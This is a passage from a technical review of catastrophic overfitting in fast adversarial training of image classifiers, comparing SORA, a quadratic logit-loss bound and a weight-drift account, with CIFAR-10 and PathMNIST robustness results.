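Teymourian and colleagues use the term *epsilon overfitting* for this pattern, in which the network does well at some step sizes and badly at smaller ones in the same direction. When they trained at a larger radius, the peak in accuracy moved to a larger step size.

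These figures also show that a quadratic model fitted at the image would not describe the whole step. Accuracy rises by 53 percentage points between 3/255 and 5/255, so the network must misclassify at least 53% of the test images at 3/255 and classify them correctly at 5/255. At 17/255 it misclassifies 58.8%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least 12% of the images must be in both groups, going from wrong to right to wrong again along one straight line. If the network errs when the loss passes some threshold, the loss for these images must rise, fall and rise again, but a quadratic can change direction only once along a line.

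Teymourian and colleagues use the same curve to argue for a quadratic model, because accuracy changes smoothly at small radii. The two readings are compatible. A quadratic can capture the first bump in the loss, which is enough for an attacker to stop near its top, but it does not give the worst-case loss over the full radius.

### Measuring the turn for free

FGSM training already computes one input gradient for the attack. It then backpropagates from the perturbed image to update the weights, and carrying this pass one layer further gives the input gradient there too. *PertAlign* is the cosine between the two:

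$$\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x'),\,\nabla\ell(x'+\alpha v)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the random starting point and $v$ the direction of the step, usually the gradient's signs. It costs almost nothing, and it looks along the attack direction, where gradient alignment looks in random ones.

Its link to curvature follows from a short calculation. After a small step, the gradient is about $g+\alpha Hv$. Only the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$ can turn it, and the angle of the turn is about $\alpha\|(Hv)_\perp\|/\|g\|$. Since the cosine of a small angle $\theta$ is about $1-\theta^2/2$,

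$$1-\text{PertAlign}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

Curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient has no effect on the measure to this order. In one training run, PertAlign started to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment and the ELLE error began to change at about the same time but required more computation.

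SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Along the direction $p$, the quadratic model of the loss rises by $\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2p^\top Hp$. If $g'$ is the gradient after a step of $\alpha$, then $p\cdot g'=\|g\|_1+\alpha\,p^\top Hp$, which gives the curvature without a Hessian. The model peaks at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio $r$ compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. If the slope has halved, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the step reached. In the example $0.1+8s-8s^2$, the slope goes from 8 to $-8$, so $r=-1$ and the formula gives half the step, which is where the loss is highest. If the slope has not fallen, the quadratic has no peak and SORA uses the largest step it allows, $2\varepsilon$.

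In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, averages $r$ over recent batches, and applies the result to the next batch. It also draws a separate step for each pixel value, between 0 and $\alpha^*$. This keeps the number of network passes the same as in random-start FGSM training.

Teymourian and colleagues compared the methods with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. All the networks are PreActResNet-18s trained at 8/255:

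| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| Random-start FGSM | 82.61% | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 83.74% | 40.63% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
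| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA is no better than N-FGSM, and its step size stayed at the maximum for nearly all of training, so the second-order formula contributed little to its robustness there. PathMNIST is a better test of the formula, because the step size kept changing and most of the other fast methods collapsed. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Two-step PGD was still 5 points more robust than SORA, but it needs three forward and backward passes per batch, while SORA needs two.

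GradAlign's failure on PathMNIST does not seem to be due to poor tuning. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights, and the best reached 8.65% accuracy under PGD. Keeping the gradient stable in random directions may not be enough when the loss curves much more in adversarial directions.

### A bound that is quadratic in the logits

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let $z$ be the logits at the clean image and $z'$ the logits at the perturbed one. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and its Hessian with respect to them has no eigenvalue above $\tfrac12$, so

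$$L(z')\;\le\;L(z)+(q-y)\cdot(z'-z)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|^2 ,$$

where $q$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at the clean image and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Their method trains on the right-hand side instead of the left.

The bound is quadratic in the change of the logits, which can depend on the perturbation in any way, so it does not limit input-space curvature. It also bounds the loss only at the point the attack found. If the logits at the FGSM point are the same as at the clean image, the bound equals the clean loss, however high the loss rises between the two points. The bound can still discourage one symptom of the collapse, in which the network becomes far more confident at the FGSM point than at the clean image. The true loss at the FGSM point then falls, but the squared change in the logits grows.

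You and Lee added the bound to several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They kept it for the whole of training in these runs:

| Attack used in training | Clean, usual loss | Clean, bound | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 79.75% | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 80.76% | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| ELLE | 82.14% | 77.60% | 43.52% | 45.51% |
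| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53% | 80.24% | 48.33% | 49.91% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% | 71.13% | 43.34% | 38.48% |

The bound improves results by 1.5 to 2 points when the training attack is reliable. It also generally lowered the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images. With random-start FGSM the bound makes results worse, which You and Lee attribute to misleading training examples, because smoothing the network around a badly chosen point does not help where the loss is highest. Even with a better loss, training therefore still needs perturbations close to the worst one.

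### Drift in the weights

All these accounts describe the collapse in terms of how the loss changes with the input. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and every 100 batches saved both the current weights and their running average over recent training.

Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The running average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, and those with the smallest margins tended to lose it first.

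Pan then evaluated the model along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at every point. For pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, and it was no lower at the collapsed current weights than at the robust averaged ones.

Pan concludes from this that the collapse is a drift along directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. The gradient along these directions is close to zero, so noise can move the weights and gradient descent does not move them back. One example is a change to the last layer that widens the margins without altering any prediction, since the gradient of cross-entropy approaches zero as the margin grows. Averaging the weights over many steps cancels much of the noise, which would explain why the averaged weights stay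 robust for longer.

There is some warning before PGD accuracy collapses, as the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. This cosine compares two attack directions, so it is not the same quantity as gradient alignment. The decline is too fast to detect with one check per epoch. The collapse itself can't be detected with a weak attack, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

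To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The base method penalises differences between clean and perturbed logits. It collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them, and the runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

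### Drift or curvature

The two accounts use different terms but overlap. Suppose a change in the weights keeps the loss low at the clean image and at the FGSM point but makes it much higher under PGD. The loss must then either rise elsewhere in the box and fall again towards the FGSM point, or rise in a direction that the gradient at the image does not indicate. In both cases, the loss has become less linear in the input. Pan's flat direction in weight space and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's bent loss surface can therefore describe the same event, and Pan's early warning is itself measured in input space.

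On the curvature account, training pushes the weights towards collapse because bending the loss is an easy way to lower the training loss, whereas on Pan's account there is almost no push. Pan's results with plain FGSM are evidence against the second view. Resetting the weights there gave only 38.34% robust accuracy, about what the running average achieves without resets. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which drags the average along. Such a bias would be expected if training favours the collapsed weights, and it means that the assumption of unbiased drift fails for the method on which Pan measured the collapse.

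The flat training loss is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pan trained with label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. If 40% of the probability is spread evenly over ten classes, the loss cannot fall below 1.44, and guessing uniformly gives 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a change of 7.5% is 0.14, a sixth of that range. A change of that size could be enough to provide a modest but steady incentive to bend the loss. The comparison also starts from averaged weights, which could hide an improvement because they may have a lower loss than individual checkpoints for unrelated reasons.

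Intervention experiments support curvature as the cause of the collapse in plain FGSM training. GradAlign acts only on how the gradient's direction changes in input space, and it prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested. Pan's account adds that the network does not recover because, once the FGSM point is harmless, the training loss contains almost no information about the adversarial examples elsewhere in the box. One could test the remaining disagreement directly by training without label smoothing and measuring how the FGSM loss changes between checkpoints just before and just after the collapse. A clear fall would support the curvature account, and a constant loss would support Pan's.
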